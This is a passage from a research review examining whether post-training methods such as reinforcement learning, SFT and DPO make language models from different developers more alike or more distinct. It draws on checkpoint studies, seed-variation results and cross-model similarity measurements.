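Under this formula, reward training can therefore push models together or apart. When both labs reward only answer 1, which is already fairly common in both models, that answer comes to dominate both and the distance between them shrinks. If the only rewarded answer starts out rare, a shared reward can push the models apart. With the same $\beta$, starting probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 for that answer become about 0.45 and 0.28. The models can also move apart when several answers earn the reward, as in the last row. The formula multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so each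 model keeps its existing preference between them.

In every row, each model becomes more repetitive. The chance that two answers from the same model match rises from 0.38 to between 0.50 and 0.78. This is common but not guaranteed, since a small reward for the least likely answer would even out the probabilities. Each model can therefore become more repetitive whether the models are becoming more or less like each other.

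The formula also supports the premise that a model mostly builds on what it already does. With these settings, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.001 can rise to only about 0.007, even if it is the only correct one. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to explore such unlikely answers, says that multiplying by the reference probability inherently causes them to be neglected.

### Where real training departs from the formula

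The formula describes an ideal end point, and training may not get there. Some developers also leave out the penalty altogether. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified model that picks among a fixed set of answers and adjusts a score for each one in small steps to increase its average reward. For answers $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$,

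$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ minus the model's current average reward.

Suppose answers 1 and 2 are both correct and answer 3 is wrong. Lab A's starting model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average reward is 0.8 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so answer 1's lead over answer 2 grows, although both are correct. In lab B's model the same calculation favours answer 2. The same checker would therefore push the two models towards different answers, much further apart than in the last row of the table. The drift slows as the models improve, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of the model's answers that are still wrong.

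Sinha and colleagues also trained an agent on a small grid with several equally good destinations. Under the standard method, the agent visited mostly one of them, even with an added incentive to explore. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred led the agent to visit all of them.

By contrast, a theorem in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) implies that, under certain conditions, reward training without a penalty ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one. That model would drop the wrong answer and keep the two right ones in their original ratio of 5 to 3. The predictions differ because the two analyses simplify the training update in different ways. Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as reweighting the whole distribution, which multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor. In the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, the update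 multiplies the more frequent answer's probability by a larger factor.

Real networks may also be unable to represent the ideal result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that with a very small penalty, training will concentrate the model's output on a few valid answers, because that is easier than learning to exclude every invalid answer while keeping all the valid ones.

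Experiments with small models show something like this concentration. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on mixtures of maths data in recognizable formats, including ordinary prose and two styles of computer code, then rewarded them for correct answers to school maths problems. Models with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to one format during their first pass through the questions. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats, with about the same accuracy.

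Reward training didn't always favor the format that was most common at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in the style of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in that of another, TinyGSM, yet ended up using TinyGSM's. A model pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 began with a similar split but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's style and became less accurate. Models with a billion parameters tended to end up answering in prose.

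This is good evidence that reward training can amplify a small difference in pretraining into a complete difference in format. It also supports convergence, because models that started with different formats often ended up with the same one. Across most of the mixtures, the 150-million-parameter models came to use TinyGSM's format, usually because it gave them the highest accuracy.

Reward training also has mixed effects on how models reason. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths, using 240 questions and 16 responses per question from each. The reward-trained model used fewer distinct strategies, but some of them did not appear in the base model's responses. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing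 from 16 samples.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) supports the middle position that reward training can build strategies the base model lacked, but only from what the model learned in pretraining. Models that had seen few chains of simple steps never reliably learned to compress them into shortcuts. A control model that had seen about as many individual steps, without the chains, did no better. So different pretraining can lead to different reasoning styles even if developers use identical rewards. However, none of these experiments compares leading models from different companies.

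### RL's Razor

How far reward training moves a model also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. They tried dozens of settings, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had moved less, as measured by KL divergence on that task, and had lost less of its ability on unrelated tests. They call reinforcement learning's preference for solutions near the starting model RL's Razor.

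Two differences between reinforcement learning and SFT could explain this. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, and it also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning, while adding wrong answers from another model to SFT data worked much like SFT. The model therefore stayed close to where it started because it trained on its own samples.

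In a toy experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. SFT trained the network to copy an arbitrary choice among the even digits, while reinforcement learning let it keep giving the correct answers it already favored. When SFT instead used the correct labels closest to what the network already did, it preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning.

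Staying close to the starting model preserves differences between models as well as similarities, so this does not show that training makes models converge. Two models with the same starting point should remain fairly close under similar rewards, but two that start with different habits may keep them. Conflicting rewards can also separate models even when each moves as little as possible. In the first row of the table, each lab's model is as close to the reference as it can be for the average reward it earns, and the distance between them is still 0.71.

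SFT can move a model much further, but the direction depends on the examples. The Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon teams both trained on responses from DeepSeek models, which would tend to make their models more like DeepSeek's. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds for the largest models.

### Repeating a run with a different seed

If early accidents matter, repeating a training run with a new seed should produce a noticeably different model. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, which credits a video on X, an OpenAI developer who posts there as "Roon" said that a model's personality can shift with every training run even if the data stay the same, and that OpenAI tries to limit the drift. The Decoder attributes the shift to random elements such as reinforcement learning. Roon is well placed to know, but the article gives no measurements.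 A shift that devoted users notice could still be small compared with the difference between two companies' models.

In published results, accuracy varies modestly when reinforcement learning is repeated with different random seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) ran it with three seeds on each of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.19 percentage points for one version and 1.08 for the other, though it reached 3.36 on one of the five benchmarks.

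*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) is more informative because it also varies the reward. It trained models to write code under different rules for which test cases counted, with three seeds for each rule. The 32-billion-parameter models reached almost the same accuracy with a strictly filtered set of tests (61.7%) as with all the tests (61.6%), and these figures varied by half a percentage point or less between seeds. But the choice of reward did affect how the models failed. Across seeds, those trained on the filtered tests consistently failed more often by exceeding limits on computing resources.

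Seeds can matter more for details of form. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that were identical except for the seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at a similar length, between 132 and 152 words, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A program that looks for that line would work well with one model and badly with another.

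Weights are weaker evidence of whether reward training pushes models apart or together. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) ran reinforcement learning 20 times on small models, letting each run change a different random 1% of the weights. Nearly all the runs matched or beat training every weight. This shows that many different weight changes can reach the same score, but models with different weights can still give the same answers, so it doesn't show that the models behaved differently.

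These repetitions are some evidence that accidents matter, mostly for format. Each had only about three seeds and focused on accuracy, so they can't show how much a leading model's personality would change if its developer trained it again.

### Different rewards and examples

Developers almost certainly aim for different behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how laboratories shape a model's manner through "character training", which Anthropic introduced with Claude 3. OpenAI has said that it uses reward signals from various sources, and that it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT focused on personality and helpfulness.

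Training can also amplify small differences between sets of examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions and controlled the share of example answers that matched each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. When one group's answers made up the majority, the models favoured that group by more than the examples did. Two developers whose examples leaned 60 to 40 in opposite directions would therefore get models that differed more than their examples did.

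Training sequences that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least, while SFT alone and sequences that ended with direct preference optimization (DPO) exaggerated it more. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. But reinforcement learning was worse than SFT at undoing a preference. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced examples could bring any of the 11 starting models back to neutral, but when the sequence included reinforcement learning, no mixture of examples worked for some of the models. This fits the premise about a model's own samples, because a model can't be rewarded for the other side's answer if it never gives it.

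OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident of this kind in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

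The habit spread to training samples without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a quirk, the model produces it more often, and developers then reuse the model's outputs as training examples. It found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

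At first, a loop like this makes one company's models more distinctive. But many other developers train on those models' outputs, which can spread the quirk to their own models.

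## What changes at each stage of post-training

Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's outputs less varied, both for a single input and across different inputs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). To find which stage of post-training is responsible, later studies compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saved at successive points in training. These checkpoints share one base model, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of post-training.

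Few models come with a checkpoint for each stage of training. Developers of closed models don't release base versions, so a researcher who studies only closed models can't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the models, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. Most open models don't come with the full set of checkpoints either, but *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo, Instella and some variants of Llama 3.1 as exceptions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, which made the Olmo models and Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

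Most of these studies measure within-model similarity. Only one of the stage comparisons below directly measures whether different models grow alike.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, but with different data. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

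Each checkpoint produced 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested questions. The researchers removed any written-out reasoning and measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. The table gives changes in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100%.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
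|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The 38-point loss for Instruct is the net result of two steps, because Instruct training starts from the Think model after its SFT. The Think SFT reduced variety to 38% of the base level, and training on the Instruct examples then raised it to 62%. SFT can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it.

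Karouzos and colleagues think the source of the examples matters. Only two models wrote the responses that Think was trained to imitate, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the Instruct examples also differ in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning and adding tool use. The researchers didn't vary the number of source models on its own.

The effect of a stage also depends on how much variety the earlier stages left. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct, which still had variety to lose, but only 4 from Think, which had little. Both versions ended at about the same level. This makes it hard to name one stage as the cause of repetition in general.

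The written-out reasoning does not seem to make the Think models' answers less varied. When the researchers made the models answer without it, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school maths problems and by 32 on geometry, but the answers were no more varied.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. A base model may get a maths problem wrong in six different ways, and training that removes the errors also removes that variety. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained, compared with 57% to 64% on maths and under 10% on one of the two coding tests.

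Stories have no correct answer, so how much variety to give up for quality is a matter of taste. The average distance between stories written for the same prompt fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for both Think and Instruct. Yet a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording, with a measure of distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

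RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because these models also improved much less than Think. They solved 50% to 61% of the school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Variety also depended somewhat on the type of reward: models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88%.

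### A tendency already present in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals a narrowness that pretraining has already produced. They first took SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at two sizes each, and sampled 50 answers from every checkpoint to each of the 100 open-ended prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study.

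After SFT, the average similarity among a model's responses was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and later stages raised it only modestly. The prompts with the most repetitive responses after SFT were nearly the same ones after DPO and RLVR, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

This seems to conflict with the 23-point loss that Karouzos and colleagues found when Instruct went through DPO, but the two results may be compatible. The base model's average distance in that study was 0.32, and 23% of that is only about 0.07, which is a large share of the original variety but a small shift on a similarity scale that runs up to 1.

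Other behaviour can also change most at SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 could recall information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. But SFT comes first in all these chains, so it has the most to change, turning a model that continues text into an assistant. These comparisons can't show what DPO would do if it came first.

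Fortier and colleagues tested what SFT adds by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a …". None of the 30 metaphors was about the five topics they later tested, or used the comparisons they expected for those topics. The model still came to favour one comparison each for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though it did so much less strongly for hope.

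The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the model already favoured that metaphor, it appeared in 48% to 92% of new responses, depending on the topic. The model's sixth most common metaphor appeared in only 1% to 12% of responses when it was the one added. Adding an example that called time a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its responses.

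Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results support a weaker claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time were enough for a model to learn it. Repetition is common in real training data. For example, Ettinger and colleagues repeated many maths prompts up to 16 times, with different responses. A model could plausibly learn a phrase that recurs across thousands of examples, even if the base model rarely used it.

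The most direct evidence comes from base models themselves. Asked simply to continue "Here is a metaphor about time", they gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the answers much more uniform. With that opening, Fortier and colleagues found these favourites in 100 responses per topic:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
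| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

The table also shows that three base models from different developers shared some preferences before post-training and differed in others. They had the same favourite for doubt and the same favourite for language. Their favourites for nostalgia and hope differed, though the ones for hope are closely related.

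Post-training sometimes changed Llama's favourites, so it may not simply pass these preferences on. Changing the example metaphors in the prompt could also change a base model's favourite. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several candidates, and that the prompt or the training data can determine which one it favours.

Recent base models, including Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, have trained on instructions and worked answers, so a behavior already present in a base model may not come from ordinary web text. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues think this may be because its pretraining included more assistant-like text. They tested only one kind of task, on five topics, with fairly small models.

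### How much the result depends on the recipe

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures how often a model gives essentially the same answer each time it is asked a question. Each model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ten times each. An algorithm then grouped responses that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The "single-cluster rate" is the share of questions for which all ten responses ended up in one group. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a model might say all ten times that they pass through harmlessly.

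On 200 questions, the repetition rate was 1.0% for the base version of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 28.5% for the post-trained version. But it was only 5.5% for Meta's post-trained Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and 1.0% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't always produce the same amount of repetition.

The size of the gap is less certain. The three models differ in size as well as training, and the measure depends heavily on response length. In a test on 50 questions, Qwen3's rate fell from 32% with a 40-token limit on responses to 8% with a 200-token limit. A model that tends to answer briefly may therefore look more repetitive.

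Liu also followed two training chains, Zephyr and Tülu 3, that have a checkpoint for each stage. Zephyr starts from Mistral's base model and ends with DPO, while Tülu 3 ends with DPO and RLVR. The table gives the single-cluster rate, with the average number of groups among the ten responses in parentheses.

| Chain | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0% (9.28) | 1.5% (8.63) | 4.0% (8.01) |
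| Tülu 3 | 0% (9.46) | 0% (9.02) | 0.5% (9.31) |

Liu concludes from thin data that DPO rather than SFT drives the collapse. Zephyr's rates of 1.5% and 4.0% represent only three and eight of 200 questions, and the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages. In Tülu 3, the number of groups rose again after SFT and ended close to where it began.

This looks inconsistent with Fortier and colleagues' finding that Tülu 3's responses were already very similar after SFT and became slightly more so later. Much of the difference is probably due to how similarity was measured. Liu grouped responses by spelling, so two responses that make the same point in different words usually count as different. When Liu grouped Qwen3's responses by embeddings instead, the single-cluster rate on the full set of 790 questions rose from 40% to 79%. Karouzos and colleagues also found that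 wording can become more varied while meaning narrows.

Across the three studies, post-training usually makes the content of a model's outputs more repetitive. The size of this increase and the stage at which most of it occurs both vary with the training recipe. More repetition within one model does not by itself show that different models become more alike.

### Two models compared stage by stage

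Qiu and colleagues addressed that question by comparing checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 from the same stage of post-training, first SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The analysis covers 263 open-ended prompts with at least 30 usable responses per checkpoint.

The two models' responses became more similar in content after SFT, mostly during DPO. The average embedding distance between them was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Measures of matching sentences and shared wording also showed increasing similarity.

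Some differences in form grew while others shrank. Between SFT and RLVR, the models' responses differed more often in whether they had headers, stock openings, or stock closings. But the models became more alike in how densely they used lists. The difference in their vocabulary range grew at DPO and then shrank at RLVR.

The fall in embedding distance has two possible explanations, which have different implications for the claim that models converge. Under the same assumptions as for the time metaphors, the distance between two models splits into two parts, much as the total spread did:

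$$\text{between-model distance}=\text{average within-model distance}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|m_A-m_B\|^2$$

$m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two models' mean vectors for a prompt, so the second part measures how far apart their typical responses are.

Suppose that after SFT each model had a within-model distance of 0.200 and the second part was 0.052, for a total of 0.252. If DPO then made each model more repetitive, reducing its within-model distance to 0.120, the total would fall to 0.172 even if the second part didn't change, meaning the models' typical responses were as far apart as before. These within-model figures are invented, but a drop of this size is realistic, since DPO reduced the variety of Olmo 3 Instruct by roughly 0.07 in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, which used other tasks and another encoder.

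The fall from 0.252 to 0.172 doesn't by itself show that the models' typical responses moved closer together, because each model's own responses may have become less varied. Qiu and colleagues also measured within-model distances at each stage, and subtracting their average from the between-model distance would separate the two explanations. For a user who compares one response from each model, the distance before subtraction is still the relevant number, because the two responses will be more alike in either case.

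Mismatches in form also need careful interpretation, because they can become more common without the models diverging. If two models both went from using headers in 10% of responses to using them in 50%, the share of mismatched pairs would rise from 18% to 50%, even though the models would still use headers equally often. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tracked how often each model used headers and stock openings, and they conclude that these conventions diverged.

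### Do these results apply to other developers?

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are a poor stand-in for models from two competing companies because they come from the same institute and share post-training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, describes a post-training pipeline that follows Tülu 3's three stages and uses an adapted version of its SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues then built the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct on that adapted data. About 21,800 of their DPO prompts also come from sets created for Tülu 3.

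Shared data could explain part of the growing similarity in content. Models from competing developers with separate data might converge less, or not at all. The divergence in form is more informative because it occurred even though the models shared data and a developer. Competitors' models have more room to differ, though developers may also copy one another's conventions.

The two models have different base models, from Meta and the Allen Institute. This makes the comparison more like real competition, but it also makes the causes harder to separate, since post-training may build on existing differences between the base models. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), several copies of a model differed only in the last stretch of pretraining and then went through identical SFT and DPO. A small gap in ability remained, which must have come from pretraining.

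A more basic limitation is that the comparison lacks a proper starting point. Base models often don't answer a bare question, so Qiu and colleagues gave them three worked examples first, while the later checkpoints received only the question. The examples affect the form of the response. The researchers had to discard 9% of the Olmo base model's responses when the examples had formatting and 24% when they didn't, compared with under 2% for the final model.

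For this reason, Qiu and colleagues use the base models only as a reference and focus on changes after SFT. Their data can show that DPO brought the two models' responses closer together than they were after SFT, but not whether post-training as a whole made the models more or less alike. The related conclusion that distinctive habits of form emerge during SFT is reasonable, but it depends on this uneven comparison with the base models.

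The small effect of RLVR may not carry over to leading models either. Ettinger and colleagues report that one pass through their reinforcement learning data could take seven days on five server nodes. Leading companies have far more computing power but rarely publish the size of their runs.

Longer reinforcement learning runs can change behaviour considerably. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think first trained for 750 steps, and a later version continued to 2,300. The later version scored 68.1 on a hard instruction-following test, up from 47.6, but its score on a general chat test fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped because it ran out of computing resources, while performance was still improving. These results don't show whether longer training would make different developers' models more or less alike, but they are a reason not to assume that the effect stays small.

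### Base and finished models from four developers

No published study appears to follow independent developers' models through matching stages and measure how much they differ. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, which compares base models with finished models. They trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of four models to recognize which model wrote a text. The models were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

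The classifier was right 87.3% of the time for base models, where guessing would give 25%, and 96.3% of the time for the post-trained versions. A weaker classifier, built on an older language model called BERT, showed a larger gap, from 66.0% for base models to 91.5% for post-trained ones. On its face, this supports the view that post-training makes models more distinctive.

In tests on two models at a time, the main classifier distinguished five of the six pairs of base models more than 95% of the time. The exception was Llama and Qwen, where accuracy rose from 81.7% for the base versions to 97.8% after post-training. Most pairs were therefore easy to tell apart before post-training, which doesn't fit the idea that models start out nearly identical and diverge only afterwards.

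The two groups also had different tasks. Base models continued passages of web text, while post-trained models answered chat prompts. A model's habits, such as how it opens a reply, have more chances to appear in chat responses. One token was enough to identify the post-trained models with about 50% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues told those models to use plain text without formatting, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, so formatting was a small part of what distinguished them.

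A classifier can also become more accurate because each model's responses vary less, even if the average difference between models stays the same. Suppose one model averages 200 words per response and another averages 250. If both vary widely in length, a classifier often can't tell from length which model wrote a response. If the averages stay the same but every response falls within ten words of its model's average, the classifier can identify the model from length alone every time. Since post-training usually makes models more repetitive, some of the gain in accuracy may come from this effect.

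Existing checkpoints allow a better test. Zephyr and Tülu 3 come from different developers, start from different base models and have public versions at each stage. Liu collected responses from both to the same 200 questions, but compared each model only with itself. Comparing the two models at each stage, and subtracting each model's own variation, would show whether their typical responses became more or less alike. The two models are not fully independent, though, because Zephyr's DPO used the UltraFeedback preference dataset and Tülu 3 generated its preferences with an expanded version of the UltraFeedback method.

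## Whether newer models differ more from one another

To test whether leading models now differ from one another more than they used to, researchers need to give the same prompts to models released in different years, rather than compare checkpoints. Four studies from 2026 did this, and their main results range from steady convergence to growing differences on most measures. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked and which models they compared.

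### Ideas in open-ended answers

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the 100 open-ended queries from the Artificial Hivemind study and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of 1.

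The researchers grouped the models' 27 release months into nine periods of three release months each. Within each period, they measured the embedding distance between every pair of models from different developers, then fitted a straight line to see how the distances changed from period to period. This is the most direct test of whether newer models differ more from one another, because it compares only models from the same period.

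On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real-world queries, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and most of that fall came after the start of 2025. The fitted line for the Alternate Uses Task was about eight times as steep as the one for the real-world queries.

To check whether the choice of models mattered, Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each developer in each period. Every run showed a decline on both sets of prompts. But this check is weak for the earliest periods, which contain few models, because a developer's only model in a period appears in every run. The earliest pairs also had the most influence on the fitted lines, so the trend depends heavily on a few old models.

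With only one response per prompt, the data can't show whether the models became more alike or each became more repetitive. The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints have the same ambiguity. In the Alternate Uses Task, the encoder turned each model's whole list of uses into one vector. Two long lists can have similar vectors because both cover many common ideas, so the distance would also tend to fall if newer models wrote longer lists.

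Qiu and colleagues used different models and a different encoder, and found that the average embedding distance between model families fell by 10.0% between 2024 and 2026. They compared 15 open models, one per year from each of five families: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's Olmo, Z.ai's GLM and IBM's Granite. Each model gave at least 30 usable responses to each of 279 open-ended prompts.

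When the researchers matched the same responses sentence by sentence, however, the distance rose by 9.6%. Newer models may give the same gist but support it with different details. For example, two models might both recommend a short holiday by the sea, with one discussing trains and the other hotels. Differences in length could also explain part of the rise, because sentences in a long response often have no counterpart in a short one, and the gap in length between models grew by 31.5% over the same period. Either way, the evidence for convergence in content is limited to the gist.

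### Benchmark questions

Qiao and colleagues gave 32 models from six families 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks, including multiple-choice exams, school maths and trivia. They collected one response per prompt and measured the distance between two models as the average distance between their response vectors. For each model, they averaged its distances to all models from other families. This average tended to be lower for newer models (its correlation with release date was −0.52).

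The correlation was nearly the same with three other encoders, between −0.52 and −0.55, so a quirk of one encoder doesn't explain it. The more serious problems are with the questions and the choice of models.

Most of the questions have a right answer, so models agree more as they improve. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right, independently of each other, and their wrong answers never match. They agree on 36% of the questions. If both improve to 90%, they agree on 81%, even if their behaviour is otherwise no more alike. This convergence is real and matters to anyone who uses models to answer factual questions, but it is weak evidence about whether two models would write similar emails or need similar prompts.

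The roster also includes GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that was trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Its average distance to the other models was about 88.5, while the closest pair of models was 6.8 apart. All but one of the other 31 models came out between April 2024 and early 2026. Based on the listed release dates, GPT-2 accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in release date. Including it would make the trend line slope downward even if the other 31 models showed no trend. Qiao and colleagues don't report the correlation without GPT-2.

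Comparing each model with models from every year can also create a false trend. Suppose labs A and B each released one model in 2024 and three in 2026. A's 2024 model writes 100 words per response and B's writes 120. A's 2026 models all write 200 words and B's all write 220. The difference between the labs is 20 words in both years. But comparing each model with all of the other lab's models gives an average difference of 80 words for the 2024 models and 40 for the 2026 models. The newer models look closer to the rest only because most of the models are new. In the real roster, 22 of the 32 models date from 2025 or 2026.

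The mix of developers also changed. All eight Claude models came out in May 2025 or later, while all five Llama models came out by April 2025. If Claude models answer benchmark questions in a more typical style than Llama models, that difference between developers will look like a change over time.

These results are therefore weak evidence that leading assistants have become more alike in general. The developer also still matters, since 21 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family.

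### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses a much simpler test that doesn't need embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", eight times each. The test checks only whether the answers match, so length and formatting have no effect.

Each model's score shows how unusual its answers are among the answers of all the other models. An answer with probability $p$ in that pool scores $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the model's score is the average over all its answers. Suppose 80% of the other models' answers to "Name a cheese" are cheddar and 5% are gouda. A model that answers "cheddar" scores about 0.3 bits, and one that answers "gouda" scores about 4.3. (The actual formula adds a small correction so that an answer no other model gave doesn't score infinity.)

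Agreement was very high. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When the models could pick any word at all, 46% of answers were "serendipity". Parikh also compared the models with people, using published surveys in which US students listed members of a category. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up on average 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of people's first answers. Only 31% of people named an oak first. The students' task was somewhat different, since they listed as many examples as they could, but the embedding studies above lack this kind of human baseline.

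The trend over time is much less clear than the overall agreement. Among 58 models from six major developers, newer models tended to give more common answers than older ones from the same developer, but the rank correlation between release order and score was −0.27, which was barely statistically significant. When Parikh separated small models such as Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku from flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Without this separation, a developer that released a flagship first and a small model later could appear to show a trend over time when only model size had changed.

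The weak average combines opposite trends. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers. Claude models did too until the most recent generation, which moved partly away from them. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of the 105 models, 1.00 bits, but Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Fable 5 chose gouda and mango in all eight runs, so its unusual answers were at least partly stable preferences. Excluding Claude makes the decline significant again, at −0.40, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data.

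Individual releases also vary a lot. Fable 5.1 scored 1.30 bits, 0.46 lower than Fable 5. By comparison, the GPT series fell 0.82 bits in total from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, with several reversals. Anyone comparing only two or three flagships can therefore easily mistake the quirks of one release for a trend.

Like Qiao and colleagues, Parikh compared each model with models of all ages, so newer models could have scored lower just because there were more of them. He checked this by rescoring the models against pools with equal numbers of models from three periods, and their ranking hardly changed. This check makes the one-word results more reliable than the benchmark results, although one-word answers can't be used to compare tone, structure or length.

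### Wording, layout and manner

The strongest evidence that models have become less alike comes from the other metrics that Qiu and colleagues applied to their 15 open models. From 2024 to 2026, the distance between models rose significantly on 14 of the 25 metrics and fell significantly on seven. The largest increase was in stock closings, where the share of mismatched pairs rose by 169%.

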